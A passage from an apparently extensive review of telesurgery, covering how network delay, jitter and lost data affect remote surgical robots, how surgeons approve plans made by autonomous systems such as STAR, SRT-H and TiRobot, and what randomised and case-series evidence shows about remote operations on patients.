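The most optimistic results come from Merchant, Bianco and colleagues, in *Tele-Robotic Surgery for Combat Casualty Care*. Four surgeons operated on cadavers between two university hospitals 1,096 km apart, with a total delay of 78 to 378 ms, to imitate a satellite link to a ship. In 12 gallbladder operations and 14 on the large bowel, neither the surgeons' performance ratings nor their reported workload varied with the delay. Merchant and colleagues concluded that experienced surgeons adapt quickly and can tolerate considerably more delay than earlier work had suggested.

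The bowel operations became significantly faster as the delay increased, which is a reason for caution about these results. Delay can hardly speed up surgery, so something else probably changed with it, such as practice or who was operating. Surgeon experience was strongly associated with operating time. The same factor could also have hidden some harm from delay elsewhere. A cadaver also does not breathe or bleed, so the surgeons did not have to deal with a moving target or a sudden haemorrhage.

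### Why the limits disagree

Qureshi, Manalastas and colleagues (2022), in *Communication Requirements in 5G-Enabled Healthcare Applications*, reviewed the published requirements for telesurgery and found them inconsistent, which they suggest is due to differences in tasks, equipment and simulators. One of the highest limits in their review comes from a study in which a surgeon in Baltimore controlled a robot holding a metal pin in Singapore. The researchers considered delays below 700 ms acceptable.

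| Experiment | Target | What the stated delay covers | Limit or finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nankaku and colleagues | Moving platform | Network and video processing | Up to 100 ms acceptable |
| Xu and colleagues | Simulator | Delay added to the simulator | Up to 200 ms ideal, 800 ms and above quite difficult |
| Perez and colleagues | Simulator | Delay added to the simulator | Slower from 300 ms, more errors from 500 ms |
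| Wang and colleagues | Live pigs | Everything from hand movement to picture | 320 ms, the longest delay tested |
| Merchant and colleagues | Cadavers | Network, robot and added delay | No clear harm up to 378 ms |

Movement of the target explains part of the spread. A delayed picture of a still peg shows the peg in the right place, even if the instrument has moved on, but on Nankaku and colleagues' moving platform, a picture 100 ms old can misplace the peg by up to 1.3 mm. They did not test the same tasks on a still platform, however, so one cannot tell from their experiment how much of the strict limit is due to movement.

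People also tolerate less delay on harder tasks. Fitts' law relates the time an aimed movement takes to an index of difficulty, log₂(D/W + 1), where D is the distance to the target and W is its width. Moving an instrument 40 mm to a target 10 mm wide has an index of 2.3. Shrinking the target to 2 mm raises it to 4.4. *Feasibility of long-range telesurgical robotic radical gastrectomy in a live porcine model* uses the law to explain why published limits on delay vary so widely. With a short delay, people still approach a target normally, but with a longer one they swing back and forth across it, as in the simple model of steering. They can make larger swings without missing if the target is wide.

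The longest acceptable delay can vary by hundreds of milliseconds within a single experiment, depending on which outcome is used to judge it. On Nankaku and colleagues' results, someone who objected to any significant slowing would reject even 70 ms, while someone who cared only about faults might accept 200 ms. Lim and colleagues tested how far a robot should scale down hand movements under delay. They made the choice of outcome explicit by combining speed and error into one score and varying the weight given to each. The best scale for a user depended on the weights, with smaller movements doing better as safety counted for more. The longest acceptable delay would presumably depend on the weights too.

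Finally, the stated delays include different parts of the lag. On Wang and colleagues' link, the network accounted for only about 50 of the 170 ms, so an accurate report could give either number. Nankaku and colleagues counted the network and the video processing but not the robot's mechanical lag, which they said was usually less than 100 ms, so their limit is slightly closer to the 320 ms from the pig experiments than it looks. *A Review of Robotic Surgery* describes a test on surgical models over 300 km in which commands took 18 ms to arrive and the video took 350 ms, so giving only the command delay would make the link seem much faster than it was.

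The dispute continues in a letter, *Latency thresholds in telesurgery*, in which Asif, Javaid and colleagues (2026) ask whether clinical claims about delay are over-optimistic. They consider delays below 200 ms ideal and 200 to 320 ms perhaps manageable, and are increasingly doubtful about longer delays. They also warn that real networks vary and that software for compensating for delay has had little validation. The letter has no new data, and its ranges come largely from the simulator and pig experiments already described. But its main complaint seems fair, because none of those experiments followed a living patient or animal through recovery.

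There may be no single safe limit on delay. Measured task times mostly rise smoothly with delay, as the simple model of steering predicts, so any added delay slows the work somewhat, and the tolerable amount depends on the operation.

### Jitter, lost data and broken links

Most of these experiments used a steadier connection than many hospitals could expect. Jitter, the variation in delay, was about 2 ms on Wang and colleagues' dedicated line and 0.03 ms in the cadaver operations. *A New Technological Approach to Robotic Telesurgery with Starlink* reports a short, continuous delay over a satellite link that rose to a few seconds every five minutes, perhaps because the connection was switching between satellites. A surgeon who had adapted to the short delay would suddenly have to work from a much older image.

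Zhang and colleagues had fifteen engineering students move pegs in a simulator while software dropped, delayed or cut off their commands, and tested each disturbance separately. The delays varied randomly around an average, and the outages lasted up to one, two or three seconds depending on the setting. Moving one peg took 22.1 seconds on a good connection.

| Disturbance | Mild | Medium | Severe |
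|---|---|---|---|
| Losing 10, 30 or 50% of commands in short bursts | 24.4 s | 26.6 s | 36.2 s |
| Average delay of 100, 300 or 500 ms | 27.1 s | 34.1 s | 47.9 s |
| Complete outages for about 10, 30 or 50% of the time | 28.9 s | 47.4 s | 64.3 s |

Losing commands in short bursts did less harm than losing the same proportion in long outages. The console sent about 1,000 commands a second, so many still got through between bursts. Delay reduced success the most. Participants placed almost every peg correctly on a good connection but only 92% at average delays of 300 and 500 ms. Collisions rose from at most 3 in a set of trials to 14 at 300 ms and 26 at 500 ms.

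Predictability seems to matter as well. Participants made 67 errors under the short, irregular outages of the medium setting, compared with 37 under the longer, more regular outages of the severe setting. They also made small movements to check whether the connection was back. The experiment cannot isolate the effect of jitter, because it did not compare a varying delay with a steady one of the same average length.

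In *Impact of the suboptimal communication network environment on telerobotic surgery performance*, Akasaka, Hakamada and colleagues (2022) mainly degraded the video, which Zhang and colleagues left untouched. Thirteen surgical residents stitched a model intestine over a 150 km network link, once with ample capacity and once with too little. The system reserved capacity for the robot's commands, so the shortage affected the video. Average data loss rose from 0.04% to 4.8%, while the delay from camera to monitor stayed at 92 ms.

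Stitching took 386 seconds instead of 350, and the residents' fatigue scores rose about twice as much during the task. The residents noticed coarse or doubled images but no change in delay or in how the robot handled. Two expert surgeons who rated their work found no significant difference. A hospital that monitored only delay would not have detected the problem with this link.

### Feeling the delay

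These experiments measured how quickly and accurately people could steer by hand. Nobody approved a plan, so the results do not show whether a person can judge one using late information. A limit of 100 or 300 ms for steering therefore cannot serve as a limit for approval, which depends on how quickly the plan becomes outdated.

The way people respond when they feel a delay does seem useful for plan approval. Lim and colleagues cite a later report by Anvari (2007) that surgeons adapt to delays of up to 150 ms with very little conscious effort but have to slow down deliberately above about 175 to 200 ms. Zhang and colleagues' participants also slowed down. They dropped fewer pegs at 500 ms than at 300 ms, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to greater caution under severe conditions, although collisions still increased.

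Delay may increase errors before it is long enough to make operators change how they work. In *Quantifying the effects of delays on telerobotic surgical operability*, Ichihara and Miura (2025) had eight students with no medical training stitch a virtual bowel at delays of 0 to 300 ms, in random order. They also measured blood flow in a part of the brain that combines vision with the sense of where the hands are. In the seven usable data sets, stitching errors rose between 0 and 100 ms. From 150 ms, activity linked to the dominant hand fell and errors stopped rising. At 200 and 300 ms, many participants began to make a movement and wait to see its result before making the next.

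Ichihara and Miura suggest that people lose precision without noticing at delays below about 150 ms, but notice and compensate at longer delays. This fits Anvari's report, but Ichihara and Miura inferred awareness from brain activity in seven people, which is weak evidence for what anyone consciously felt.

The warning also seems to depend on operating the delayed controls oneself. In *Effects of communication delay in the dual cockpit remote robotic surgery system*, Takahashi, Hakamada and colleagues (2023) paired eight expert surgeons with eight trainees for operations on pigs. The trainees used a local console, while the experts guided them and sometimes took over through a delayed one. At 200 ms, the experts rated the arrangement 3 out of 5, meaning uncomfortable but possible, while the trainees rated it 4.3. The groups were small, and the difference between them was not statistically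 significant at any delay.

A surgeon steering through a delay may feel that the picture is late, and tends to slow down as a result. These experiments suggest, though none tested it, that a surgeon approving a plan on a screen gets no such warning, because the plan looks and responds the same whether the information behind it is a second old or a week old. If so, the approval screen has to provide the warning, for example by showing the age of the scan and blocking approval once the patient's position no longer matches it.

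## Laboratory tests of approved plans carried out by robots

In a smaller group of experiments, a person sets or approves a task and a robot works out at least some of the motions. The robots often carry out their instructions well, sometimes more consistently than surgeons. It is much less clear whether the person would have noticed a bad plan, because researchers have mostly measured the robot's performance rather than the person's judgement.

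### Dividing the work between surgeon and robot

In the 1990s, Sheridan's group tried supervisory control on simple surgical procedures over ISDN telephone lines. *Haptics and Supervisory Control in Telesurgery*, a 1997 review of these experiments, describes delays of several seconds, very little capacity for pictures and other feedback, and a robot that lacked some useful movements. The group wanted to know which tasks the surgeon should do directly, with force feedback, and which a computer beside the patient should do from a program. They also tried having the surgeon guide an untrained assistant at the patient's side, second by second, through some tasks. Each arrangement involved trade-offs between speed and accuracy.

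The assistant received a stream of small instructions, whereas a program needs only one for a whole task. *Communication Modalities for Supervised Teleoperation in Highly Dexterous Tasks* (Zhou, Cabrera and Wachs, 2017) also examines how much a single instruction should cover. At Purdue University, ten engineering students used a two-armed robot to make a straight incision and to move three rings across a pegboard. Their control ranged from moving the tool in small steps with a keyboard to letting the robot do the whole task by itself. In between, they either traced a path for the tool or spoke a command for each action.

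The robot made the incision best under computer control, straying least from the intended line and depth. The rings were harder.

| What the student did | Interface | Time | Drops per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 60.6 s | 0.70 |
| Named each action | Speech | 77.1 s | 0.20 |
| Traced a path | Hydra hand controller | 107.9 s | 0.20 |
| Traced a path | Omega hand controller | 121.3 s | 0.20 |
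| Traced a path | Leap Motion hand tracker | 360.2 s | 1.30 |
| Moved the tool in small steps | Keyboard | 271.9 s | 0.15 |

Speaking each command took about 16 seconds longer than leaving the robot alone, but there were far fewer drops. More detailed control took even longer and did not clearly reduce drops further. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a robot can do simple tasks with minimal supervision, while harder ones benefit from more human involvement, which takes more time.

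Part of the difference may come from the interfaces, because each level of supervision used a different one. The Leap Motion and the Hydra were both used to trace a path, yet one took more than three times as long as the other. With speech, the students named the actions one at a time, so that result supports something closer to approving each action before it happens than to approving a complete plan.

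*SARTRES* (Rahman, Balakuntala and colleagues, 2021) describes a later Purdue system designed for battlefields and remote areas with poor connections. The surgeon gives no explicit instructions, but works on a simulated version of the robot as if steering it directly. Software recognises which of seven subtasks the surgeon is doing, such as approaching, grasping or lifting an object, and sends the distant robot only the subtask's name and a few details. The robot finds the object with its own camera and performs the subtask.

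On a task of moving objects between pegs, the software recognised 91.5% of subtasks on average. The robot completed 86% of subtasks but only 53.9% of whole tasks. Failures build up quickly over a series of steps. If seven steps each work nine times in ten, all seven will work less than half the time.

Rahman and colleagues also report a "degree of autonomy" of 99.33%. This is the reduction in the information the operator has to send, compared with ordinary teleoperation, estimated from the size of the compressed data. It is a good measure of how little network capacity the system needs, but it doesn't show whether the surgeon is in control.

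Oversight is weak here because nobody approves the subtask that the software infers. About one label in twelve was wrong, so a surgeon could do everything correctly in the simulation while the distant robot received a different instruction. The experiments used recorded movements, so no surgeon had the chance to notice such a mistake. If the system showed the surgeon the inferred label and waited for confirmation, the surgeon would be approving the subtask, but the work would be slower.

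### Rehearsing a plan in a virtual scene

The clearest test of planning and supervision under a long delay comes from spacecraft servicing. *Interactive Planning and Supervised Execution for High-Risk, High-Latency Teleoperation* (Kazanzides, Leonard and colleagues, 2020) describes a system built for NASA's planned OSAM-1 mission to refuel a satellite in low Earth orbit. An operator on the ground would see the robot's movements several seconds late, and a mistake could damage an expensive satellite.

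In *Teleoperation and Visualization Interfaces for Remote Intervention in Space*, by Kazanzides, Vagvolgyi and colleagues (2021), the operator starts with a three-dimensional reconstruction of the worksite. To make it, the robot photographs the satellite from several positions, and a person marks recognisable features in the pictures. Software then fits a known model of the satellite to those features, the same registration step as in bone surgery. For parts without a reliable model, such as soft insulation, the software calculates the position of each feature from two or more views and builds a surface from them.

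The operator plans, tests and adjusts the robot's motion in this virtual scene before sending anything to the real robot. While the robot carries out the plan, the operator watches and can pause at any time to go back to planning. In a pilot study, operators changed the robot's tool to pick up a fuel line, then inserted the line into the satellite's valve. They preferred the system to conventional teleoperation and succeeded more often with it.

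*A Virtual Reality Planning Environment for High-Risk, High-Latency Teleoperation*, by Pryor, Wang and colleagues, describes a 2023 version for a virtual reality headset in more detail. A plan is a series of waypoints, which the operator grabs and moves with hand controllers. The operator previews the plan by watching a second, virtual robot move through the waypoints, and can run the motion backwards and forwards at any speed. The software stores the plan as joint positions, so the real arm should repeat the motion the operator saw. During execution, the display projects the delayed camera pictures onto the virtual satellite.

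Pryor and colleagues tested this approach on a mock satellite, with a five-second delay between operator and robot. The operator had to collect a refuelling tool, held on by magnets, and push it at least 3 cm into a pipe. The virtual satellite was out of place by an estimated 3 to 5 mm. The magnets made up for that error when the robot picked up the tool, but it was too large for inserting the tool into the pipe, so operators had to confirm the alignment on the camera images.

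Any preview shows only whether a plan works in the model. In this experiment, the approver also needed the camera to find out whether the model was accurate enough. A surgeon who approves a plan on a scan would need a similar check, such as a live picture of the tool touching a known landmark.

Pausing also has limits. By the stopping formula given earlier, if the operator needed one second to notice a problem, an arm moving at 5 mm per second would travel about 30 mm before a pause took effect. Where the model is too inaccurate to trust, it would be safer to plan a short motion, let it finish and check the picture before planning the next, though this would add some waiting.

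The 2021 overview by Kazanzides and colleagues reports that, across several experiments, the largest gains came from better visualisation and from letting operators specify motions precisely. Changing the control interface often made the work feel easier without significantly improving performance. The headset, for example, reduced operators' workload but left performance about the same. An earlier version on a da Vinci console had done worse than a keyboard and mouse. Users thought this might be because it had no way to enter exact numbers and did not project the camera pictures onto the model during execution. The device therefore seems to matter less than what an approver can see and specify.

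These studies do not test automation bias, because the operators wrote the plans themselves. The operators may have succeeded more often because the preview helped them catch bad plans, or because the virtual scene helped them write good ones.

### Stitching bowel to an approved plan

STAR, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, makes its own plan and submits it to a person for approval. It stitches together two cut ends of bowel, and the join can leak if the stitches are uneven. In *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022) tested it through keyhole incisions in live pigs and on artificial bowel.

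A surgeon cuts the bowel, suspends the two ends with temporary stitches and attaches fluorescent markers to the corners. STAR tracks the markers to detect the pause at the end of each breath, and measures the shape of the tissue during that pause. Its software then works out two plans. One spaces the stitches evenly, 3 mm apart, and the other adds stitches at the corners, which are hard to seal. The software also predicts whether the tool would collide with the tissue, and generates new plans if the first ones are unusable.

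The operator chooses a plan, and STAR moves the tool to the first stitch, timing its arrival for the pause in breathing. The pause lasts 1.14 seconds, and the needle takes 0.5 seconds to pass through the tissue. An assistant clears the loose thread and STAR tightens it. STAR then takes another image. If any marker has moved by more than 3 mm since the plan began, STAR recommends a new plan. Otherwise it recommends continuing with the old one. The operator makes the decision either way. If a stitch misses, the operator adjusts the tool's position and repeats the stitch.

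This is a practical way to detect an outdated plan. The researchers chose 3 mm because a larger shift is more than half the size of the tool's jaw and would put stitches in the wrong place. The approval then covers both a set of positions and a condition for their remaining valid, and the robot checks that condition after every stitch.

On artificial bowel, STAR placed 98 of 118 stitches (83%) correctly at the first attempt. The researchers deformed the tissue three times during each join to imitate what happens in surgery. An earlier version, which Shademan and colleagues tested in open surgery in 2016, completed only 57.8% of stitches without adjustment, even though its operator monitored every sub-step. Surgeons using a da Vinci robot on the same artificial bowel made more corrections per stitch than STAR (0.44 against 0.17) and spaced their stitches less evenly, but they finished in 32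 minutes on average, compared with 55 for STAR. Re-planning and supervision took about 20 minutes of STAR's time.

In the four live pigs, Saeidi and colleagues also had the operator fine-tune the robot's position before the first stitch and approve the firing of the needle. The robot offered fewer plans and re-planned less often. A surgeon operated on a fifth pig by hand for comparison. A week later, the researchers measured how much pressure each join could hold, up to a limit of 1.2 pounds per square inch (psi).

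| Operation | Stitches | Corrections | Pressure held |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR, first pig | 24 | 4 | 0.23 psi |
| STAR, second pig | 17 | 7 | 0.12 psi |
| STAR, third pig | 24 | 11 | 1.2 psi (limit) |
| STAR, fourth pig | 21 | 7 | 1.2 psi (limit) |
| Surgeon by hand | 21 | 9 | 1.2 psi (limit) |

In live animals, the operator had to adjust 29 of STAR's 86 stitches, about one in three. Without someone watching each stitch and ready to redo it, many of the joins would have had gaps. *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* (Rivero-Moreno, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) therefore overstates STAR's autonomy in these animals when it describes the robot as needing only human approval of the plan.

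Some of the errors were probably in the plan the operator approved. Saeidi and colleagues attribute the misses on artificial bowel partly to small planning errors, along with inaccurate positioning, awkward corners and shallow bites. An operator can hardly be blamed for overlooking an error of a few millimetres on a flat picture of curved tissue, but some bad stitches still passed approval and were caught afterwards through supervision.

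The automatic check compares the positions of markers on the tissue, so it also cannot detect a tool that bends at the entry port or tissue too swollen to fit in the jaw. Both problems contributed to misses in the pigs. The average correction in the pigs was 3.85 mm, more than the movement that would have triggered a new plan.

The pressure tests are harder to interpret. Saeidi and colleagues conclude that STAR can match expert surgeons at making a leak-free join, but two of its four joins gave way at low pressure and the comparison group was a single pig. One of those two joins was in the pig with the fewest corrections, so a low correction count does not guarantee a good result. The count may be low because the robot made few mistakes or because the operator missed some, since it leaves out stitches that should have been redone but were not.

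### When the robot learns its motions

STAR shows its operator a row of planned stitches, whereas *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses no geometric plan and trains a robot to copy people. The robot clips and cuts the tubes that a surgeon closes before removing a gallbladder. It learned from about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 pig gallbladders. These included recovery manoeuvres from *ImitateCholec*, in which a person started from a mistake and showed how to correct it.

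SRT-H has two parts. The first uses recent pictures from the endoscope to issue an instruction in words, either the next task, such as grabbing the gallbladder, or a correction, such as moving the right gripper away. The second converts the instruction and the camera pictures into movements. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a news account of the work, the first part issues an instruction every three seconds and the second plans about two seconds of motion at a time.

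The robot completed all 17 steps on each of eight gallbladders that it had not been trained on. People only loaded clips and changed tools. This is impressive for soft tissue, but eight successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 31% (at 95% confidence). The gallbladders were also outside the body, so they did not bleed or move with breathing.

A surgeon has much less to approve in advance, because the robot has not yet chosen its complete path. The surgeon could read the instructions instead, and *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* argues that they make the system's decisions interpretable and let people override it by voice. This helps the surgeon steer the robot, but approving each instruction would mean making 20 decisions a minute.

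Approving the system's verbal instructions would not guarantee that the robot carries them out correctly. In a video on the *SRT-H* project page, the clip applier reaches for both tubes when it should clip only one, and the system then corrects itself. An instruction to clip one tube would have looked fine to a surgeon, because the mistake was in the motion. The instructions needed after a mistake were also less reliable. The system predicted the next task with 97% accuracy but chose the right correction only 70% of the time.

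A surgeon can still decide which task the robot should do and when. *Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance* (2026) tests this on a robot that moves only the camera, where mistakes are usually reversible. The operator speaks a command and a learned policy carries it out. In ten trials of each task, the robot always succeeded at focusing, giving an overview and stopping. It succeeded eight times each at finding and following an instrument, but only five times at levelling the horizon. All six commands are equally easy to give, so someone approving them would need to know how reliably the robot performs each one.

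A surgeon has kept more control in tests where the robot cuts tissue. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, trained a policy to remove a rabbit's appendix, using recordings from ordinary hand-held instruments, and tried it on four live rabbits. The surgeon placed the instruments, checked their starting position and handed over control. The surgeon then pressed a key to tell the robot which phase it was in (approaching, lifting or cutting) and could take back control at any time. The electric cutting current could flow only if, among other conditions, the policy had commanded it twice in a row, the jaw was closed and the operator's safety switch allowed it.

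The policy completed three of the four operations without the surgeon touching the instruments. In the fourth, a safety limit on the robot's joints stopped the arm before the policy could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

The surgeon's choice of phase was important. Yee and colleagues had intended software to recognise the phase from the video, but in the rabbits its answer matched the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time. In simulation, relying on such software cut the policy's success rate from 81% to 25%. A person can therefore contribute a great deal by making a few simple decisions, if the machine makes those decisions badly.

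The check at hand-over was less strict. It compared six measurements of the instruments' position with the range seen in the demonstrations. All six were within range in the first rabbit, but only four were in the second and third, and the surgeon handed over control anyway. Both of those operations succeeded, so the surgeon may have been right to proceed, or the range may have been too narrow. But a check that people can override in this way is only advisory, and its value depends on whether they know when to ignore it.

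The operations were also brief. The policy was in control for 15 to 34 seconds and applied current for 3.0, 3.2 and 4.6 seconds in the three cuts. The surgeon was at a nearby console. On a link with a three-second delay, a surgeon who took one second to notice a mistake would have stopped the current after about four seconds, by which time two of the cuts would have been over. Unless someone beside the patient could switch off the current, a remote surgeon's last effective decision would have been to allow it.

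Finally, someone can approve the policy itself before it is used on a patient. This is more like licensing an operator than checking a plan, and it depends on choosing the right test. Yee and colleagues compared 31 designs. In one series, they let training change progressively more of the network that interprets the images. The error in predicting a surgeon's recorded movements fell slightly, from 0.152 to 0.142. But in simulated operations, the proportion of runs with unsafe movement at the instrument's entry point rose from 6% to 69%, so an approver who saw only the prediction error would have chosen one of the most dangerous versions.

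Watching the policy operate in simulation is a better test, if the simulation is realistic. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) uses a learned video model to generate what the camera would see as the robot moves. It tested SRT-H policies on three gallbladder tasks with nine pig tissues kept out of training, and success rates in simulation were almost identical to those on the real robot. The failures included missing the duct and cutting the wrong tube. Nine tissues are too few to estimate how often rare mistakes happen, but an approver can use the method to see what kind of mistakes to expect.

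### Noticing a bad plan

STAR's operators noticed stitches that had visibly missed, which is easier than seeing from a plan that a stitch will miss. *HATS* (2026) reports a more direct test of intervention, outside surgery, using a system in which a language model plans the work of several robot arms once per task and a person can interrupt by voice. In tests designed to produce collisions, every run failed without supervision. Intervention succeeded 90% of the time, and a speech recognition error caused the only failure. Recognising speech took 1.5 seconds, which adds to the distance the arms travel before stopping. Two arms about to collide are also much easier to spot than a stitch 4 mm out of place.

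None of these experiments reports how many flawed plans people refuse, which would be the most useful thing to know about approval. Researchers could measure this by giving surgeons a mixture of sound and flawed plans without saying which were which. They would also need to count the sound plans that surgeons refused, because a surgeon who refused every plan would catch all the flawed ones.

Waiting for flawed plans to arise on their own would take too long. The four pigs needed about three plans each, or about a dozen approvals in total. If one plan in fifty had a serious flaw, a dozen plans would have a 78% chance of containing none. In that case, an operator who approved everything without looking would have the same record as a careful one.

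This gap matters because researchers are already proposing plan approval for patients. In *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) suggest that a robot could steer a catheter through the blood vessels to treat a stroke in a hospital without a specialist. Software would divide the procedure into subtasks and propose a plan for a clinician to review and approve. The robot would then carry out the plan under close supervision, pausing if it detected a fault. Local staff would learn how and when to intervene.

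The proposal sensibly combines approval with a fallback at the patient's side. But the remote specialist would have to spot a bad route on a screen, and the local staff would have to notice if a good route started to go wrong during a procedure they could not perform themselves. Training for both jobs could include deliberately flawed plans, and the results would show whether either group is ready.

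## Remote operations on patients

Surgeons have treated patients remotely in two main ways. In most soft-tissue operations, the distant surgeon steers the instruments by direct teleoperation. In some bone operations, the distant surgeon plans where each screw should go and positions a robot arm, and a surgeon beside the patient then inserts the screw. The bone operations are closer to plan approval, but direct teleoperation has stronger evidence, including a randomised trial. Results have been good with both methods, but the patients were selected and had a surgeon at the bedside ready to take over.

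### A randomised trial of direct teleoperation

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery*, report a trial with 72 patients at five Chinese hospitals. Each patient needed either a cancerous prostate removed or a tumour cut out of a kidney. A computer randomly assigned half to a remote surgeon and half to ordinary robotic surgery. Each remote link connected Beijing to Hefei, Harbin, Hangzhou or Urumqi, 1,000 to 2,800 km away.

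The remote surgeons used direct teleoperation throughout. A second console stood in the patient's operating room, where a local surgeon could take control and finish the operation if the remote system failed. Software tracked the delay and any lost video frames to give early warning of trouble. Each surgeon had done more than 500 robotic operations. They consulted the patient's hospital before operating remotely, and engineers tested the line.

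The average round-trip network delay, excluding video processing, ranged from 20.1 ms on the shortest route to 47.5 ms on the longest. Tai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and reliability of telesurgery in China*, used the same robot in an earlier trial without a comparison group. They measured 38 ms for the network, 20 ms for encoding and decoding the video and 21 ms for displaying it. If these delays simply add up, the total was about 80 ms before the robot's mechanical lag, which is below even the strictest limit proposed from bench experiments. The randomised trial therefore provides little information about long delays.

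An operation counted as a success if the surgeon followed the planned steps and did not obviously injure a large blood vessel or a neighbouring organ. Success also required that the team not switch methods, such as from remote to local control, or postpone the operation because of faulty equipment.

| Outcome | Remote surgery | Local surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Success, all randomised patients | 36 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
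| Success, patients who had the assigned surgery | 32 of 32 | 30 of 31 |
| Median operating time | 151.5 min | 135 min |
| Median blood loss | 50 mL | 50 mL |
| Cancer cells at the cut edge | 3% | 16% |
| Surgeon's workload score (median) | 29 | 48 |

The difference between 36 and 34 successes is not a sign that remote surgery works better. Nine patients withdrew, four from the remote group and five from the local one, and the researchers used a statistical model to fill in their outcomes. They observed only one failure, which was in the local group but could have happened in either. Equipment crushed a cable before the patient's anaesthetic, and the operation took place three days later.

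No patient died, needed another operation or received a transfusion. The difference in cancer cells at the cut edge comes from six cases and could be due to chance. The workload result is odd, since delay usually makes surgery harder. Wang and colleagues suggest that the surgeons may have rated the workload differently because they knew which kind of operation they had done.

### How much 32 operations can show

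The trial tested whether remote surgery was worse by more than a set margin of 10 percentage points. The estimated success rate was 2 points higher with remote surgery, and the 95% credible interval ran from 3 points lower to 15 points higher, so remote surgery passed the test.

A ten-point margin is generous, because it would allow one extra failure in ten operations. Wang and colleagues had no earlier trial to guide them and based the margin partly on published success rates for the da Vinci robot, which ranged from 79.2% to 96.5% over its development. Switching to the local console is also a fairly mild failure, since the patient still gets robotic surgery. Even so, the margin suits an early test better than a decision about routine use.

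The 32 remote operations, none of which failed, give a more direct estimate of the failure rate. If each has a probability p of failing, the probability of no failures is (1 − p)³². This falls to 5% when p is 0.089, so the result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9% (a one-sided 95% bound). Tai and colleagues also had no failures among their 18 patients. If no patient was in both studies, the combined 50 operations lower the bound to about 6%.

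A failure rate below 1% is a reasonable standard for remote prostate removal, because surgeons switch to another method in fewer than 1% of ordinary robotic prostate removals, according to Fong, Raptis and colleagues in *Clinical Recommendations for Remote Robotic Assisted Surgery*. Showing that remote surgery meets this standard would take about 300 operations in a row without a failure.

The same paper counts more than 500 remote robotic operations on people worldwide. They involve different robots, procedures and networks, and many of the reports describe a single patient, so they can't be treated as one large trial. Ben Hmido, Abder Rahim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Remote Telesurgery Versus Local Minimally Invasive Surgery* that hospitals are also less likely to publish failed or abandoned operations. Successes are easy to overcount too. A table in Fong and colleagues lists the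 randomised trial as 72 cases without a conversion, although only 32 of its patients had remote surgery.

The patients in the trial also faced lower surgical risks than many people who need surgery. The researchers screened 381 patients to enrol 72. Their rules excluded anyone who was over 80, had a body mass index above 30 or had severe heart disease. Follow-up ended after six weeks, too soon to learn much about whether the cancer would return. The surgical teams judged success themselves, knowing which patients had remote surgery, though they kept videos that others could check. One of the trial's authors worked for the robot's manufacturer.

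The trial is good evidence that very experienced surgeons can steer a robot over a fast, closely watched link. It does not test plan approval, because the surgeon made every movement. It also does not show how well the fallback works, because nobody had to take over during a remote operation.

### Planning in Beijing, inserting screws elsewhere

TiRobot, a Chinese robot for bone surgery, has an arm that holds a guide tube to show the surgeon where to insert a wire or screw. *Telerobotic Spinal Surgery Based on 5G Network* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2020) describes how a surgeon at Beijing Jishuitan Hospital used it to help treat 12 patients with fractured, slipped or narrowed spines.

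The local team first attached a tracker to the patient's spine and took three-dimensional X-ray images, which it used for registration. The images then went to Beijing, where the surgeon chose an entry point and angle for each screw and moved the robot arm remotely until the guide tube lined up with them. A local surgeon pushed a thin wire through the tube into the bone and inserted the screw. Local surgeons also supervised the arm's movements and did the rest of the operation by hand.

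The review *Remote Robotic Technology in Minimally Invasive Spinal Surgery* (2025) says the software chose the entry point and path, while Tian and colleagues say the surgeon chose them, using the software as a tool. The difference matters because someone who draws up a plan usually knows more about it than someone who approves a finished one. On Tian and colleagues' account, the Beijing surgeon drew up the plan and the local surgeon had to accept it.

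Of the 62 screws the team placed, 59 stayed inside the bone and three broke through its surface by less than 2 mm, which is still acceptable. The screws were on average 0.76 mm from their planned positions. One patient leaked spinal fluid the day after surgery, which the researchers attributed to the separate work of freeing the nerves.

The network delay averaged 28 ms, but a much longer one would probably have made little difference, because placing the wires took 41 minutes on average and the tracker let the system follow the bone. Tian and colleagues make a similar point when they contrast TiRobot with da Vinci, noting that a robot that positions a guide leaves people enough time to interact with it. *Innovative design and validation of a multi-link telesurgical robotic system* (He, He and Tang, 2025) describes a hip operation in a container hospital where a longer delay would probably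 also have mattered little. The distant expert spent ten minutes planning, about 7,000 times the link's total delay of 85 ms.

This arrangement puts a second person between the plan and the patient's tissue. ROBODOC, the bone-milling robot, makes the planned cuts itself, so an observer has to notice a mistake and stop a moving tool. With TiRobot, nothing enters the bone until a surgeon pushes it in. That surgeon can see where the tube points, feel the bone's resistance, and stop without relying on the network or a quick reaction.

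The operation also moves from less invasive steps to more invasive ones. A misplaced guide tube does not damage the bone, and a misplaced wire leaves only a narrow hole. In the operations that Tian and colleagues describe in most detail, the team took new images to confirm the wires' positions before inserting the larger screws. The team can therefore catch a mistake in the plan or the registration before the screws go in.

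These checks depend on the local surgeon's willingness to question the plan. The Beijing surgeon was the senior expert, and a less experienced colleague may find it hard to object. Tian and colleagues do not report how often local surgeons asked for a change, so good screw positions could reflect good plans, good checking or both. The series is also very small. In *Remote Robotic Spine Surgery*, a commentary on the study, Adler (2020) cautions against drawing broad conclusions from it.

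### One surgeon for several hospitals

Twice in 2019, the Beijing surgeon served operating rooms in several hospitals at once, first in two and later in three. After planning the screw positions and positioning the arm for the first patient, the surgeon waited for the local team to insert the wires and check them on images. While that team inserted the screws, the surgeon started planning for the second patient. The surgeon then returned to check the first patient's screws, and the team continued only if the screws were in the right place.

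The confirmation works like an approval gate. One expert can serve several patients this way because each operation has long stretches that need only the local team. The stability of bone also helps. If two teams want the expert at once, one can usually wait, though its patient then spends longer under anaesthetic.

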